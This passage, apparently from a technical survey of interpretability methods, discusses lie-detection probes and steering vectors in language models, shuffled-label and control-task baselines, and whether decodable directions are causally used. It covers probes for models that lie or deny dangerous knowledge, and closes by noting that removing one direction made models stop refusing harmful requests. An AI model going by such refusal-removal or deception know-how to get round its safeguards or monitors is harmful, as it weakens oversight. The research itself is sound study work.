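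The eight probes also read different tokens, which complicates the comparison of their training data. When the probe trained on facts alone read the token that ends the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement, its AUROC on Llama with the same prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the facts into a chat did not improve the score (0.885), but adding the forced answers raised it to 0.975.

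### Why passing known tests is not enough

The same researchers also tested three cues directly: how likely the model finds an answer, whether it matches a persona's private belief, and whether it follows a formatting instruction. In the formatting test, the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank the correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scored below 0.5 on two of the other four tests.

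These scores do not predict performance on the personas very well. The probe trained on replies to the same conversation scored 0.032 on Llama's formatting test but 0.901 on its personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three cue tests and only 0.171 on the personas. Following a format may differ from staying in character. Von Klinski and colleagues think other confounds remain, and a test of this kind can rule out only the cues it includes.

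Other kinds of lie provide a test of convergent validity. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B and tested it on four kinds of lie. It had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about properties such as whether it was human, but 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on these denials, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95 on new examples. The activations therefore contained information about these lies that the original direction did not capture.

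### A steering vector that only changed the answer

Steering vectors need discriminant tests too. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the vector that seemed to repair a small Llama model's reasoning cut the model's accuracy on valid inferences from 99.6% to 40.4%. All the successes in the contrast ended in "contradiction" and all the failures in "entailment", so the vector includes w, the effect of giving one answer instead of the other.

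The successes also came from prompts with worked examples, according to the paper's appendix. If the failing prompts had none, the vector also includes the effect of having examples in the prompt.

Yuan and Vlachos propose a check called Cross-Rule Transfer to expose such vectors. The researcher finds related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, then steers the model on all of them. If accuracy falls and the new errors mostly repeat the answer the vector promotes, steering has changed the model's preferred answer rather than its reasoning. Llama labeled 2 of 500 valid inferences as contradictions before steering and 298 afterwards. An unrelated quiz would not have revealed the problem, since "contradiction" is not a possible answer to a geography question.

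Steering only the final answer corrected all of Llama's errors, while steering only the tokens of its step-by-step reasoning corrected none. This is strong evidence that the vector changed the answer directly.

Qwen mislabeled many valid inferences as contradictions, and its accuracy on them was 45.2%. Its steering vector pushed it toward answering "entailment", which reduced the false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raised accuracy to 74.2%. On ProntoQA, a different reasoning task, the same vector lowered accuracy from 78% to 22%. Yuan and Vlachos treat the Qwen result only as supporting evidence because the model does not meet the 95% requirement. The result still shows that when most test items have the same answer, steering can raise accuracy by making a model favor that answer.

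The paper is less clear about weaker steering. It says that no strength restores contradictions without harming valid inferences, but a table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. The fall to 40.4% occurs at a strength of 1.5.

Better data could remove w. Each set would need equal numbers of both answers, including valid inferences that the model wrongly called contradictions. Qwen made 270 such errors in 500 attempts, but Llama made two, so Llama's errors would have to come from harder questions.

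### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A shuffled-label baseline repeats the whole procedure with randomly assigned labels. If a researcher tries 40 layers and reports the best test score, one layer may reach an AUROC of 0.60 by luck when there are few test texts. The baseline shows how often that happens. It also detects overfitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels for 200 training texts.

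Shuffling the labels does not detect confounds. If every angry text is long, shuffling breaks the labels' link to both length and anger. The shuffled baseline then falls to chance, and the real probe looks excellent by comparison, whether it detects anger or length.

Shuffled labels can also mislead in steering experiments. Yuan and Vlachos found that a vector from shuffled labels "repaired" 100% of the contradictions, which they explain by noting that it still lay along the line between the two answers. Rescaling can produce this effect. Suppose each shuffled set has 100 activations, and by chance one contains 54 that end in "contradiction" while the other contains 46. The difference in means then includes 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 of the difference between the two answers' mean activations. If the two answers account for most of the variation, rescaling the vector to the standard length turns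 this small component into a strong push toward "contradiction". A different shuffle could push the other way, so a researcher should run many shuffles and compare the vectors' lengths before rescaling them.

Hewitt and Liang introduced a related baseline, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying whether probes that label words as nouns or verbs read grammar from the activations or merely memorize each word's usual label. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it everywhere, so "walk" might always be a 7. A probe can learn this only by memorizing words. Its selectivity is

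selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with accuracies of 97% on a grammatical task and 70% on a control task has a selectivity of 27 points, while one with 98% and 92% has a selectivity of only 6. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the grammatical task, but its success is weaker evidence about grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than more complex probes of similar accuracy.

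Critics disputed what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that fixed random labels may create a fairly trivial task that does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialized model. The score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's ability to memorize.

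The author of a concept dataset could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new texts about the same topics. A high score would show that the probe can succeed by memorizing topics, which is a reason to hold out whole topics in the real test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That claim is too strong when another cue correlates with the concept. If text length does, for example, a probe that detects only length would do well on the real labels and badly on random topic labels, so its selectivity would be high.

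### Reading a concept and using it

Good test texts can show that a direction tracks anger, but not that the model uses this information when it writes a reply, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can read. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe scored 1.000 on the grammatical task of identifying who performs an action, as in "Ana promised Ben to leave", while the 14-billion-parameter model itself scored only 0.792. Jayabahu's probes could likewise read the secret bit in his game, but adding a truth direction hardly changed the answers.

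Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how much small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

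The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. When they chose the features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

The shared features were also bound to have some effect, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". As with Yuan and Vlachos's vector, these features may encode a bias toward one answer as well as, or instead of, a judgment about truth.

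Successful steering also does not show that a model normally uses the direction. Suppose a model apologizes whenever a customer reports a broken product, regardless of the customer's mood. Adding an anger direction might still make it apologize more, because later layers can respond to the direction even if they do not rely on it for ordinary messages.

A more direct test changes only the part of the activation that the direction measures. Let u be the anger direction with length 1, and suppose an angry message scores 6 along u and its calm version scores 1. The researcher runs the model on the angry message and replaces its activation h with

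h′ = h + (1 − 6)u = h − 5u

If the model normally uses this information, its reply should become more like its reply to the calm message. An equal change along a random direction, or along a direction for the word "furious", should have less effect. The model should still be able to find the order number.

Gupta and colleagues cite research on refusal as an example of such evidence. Removing one direction made several models stop refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal.
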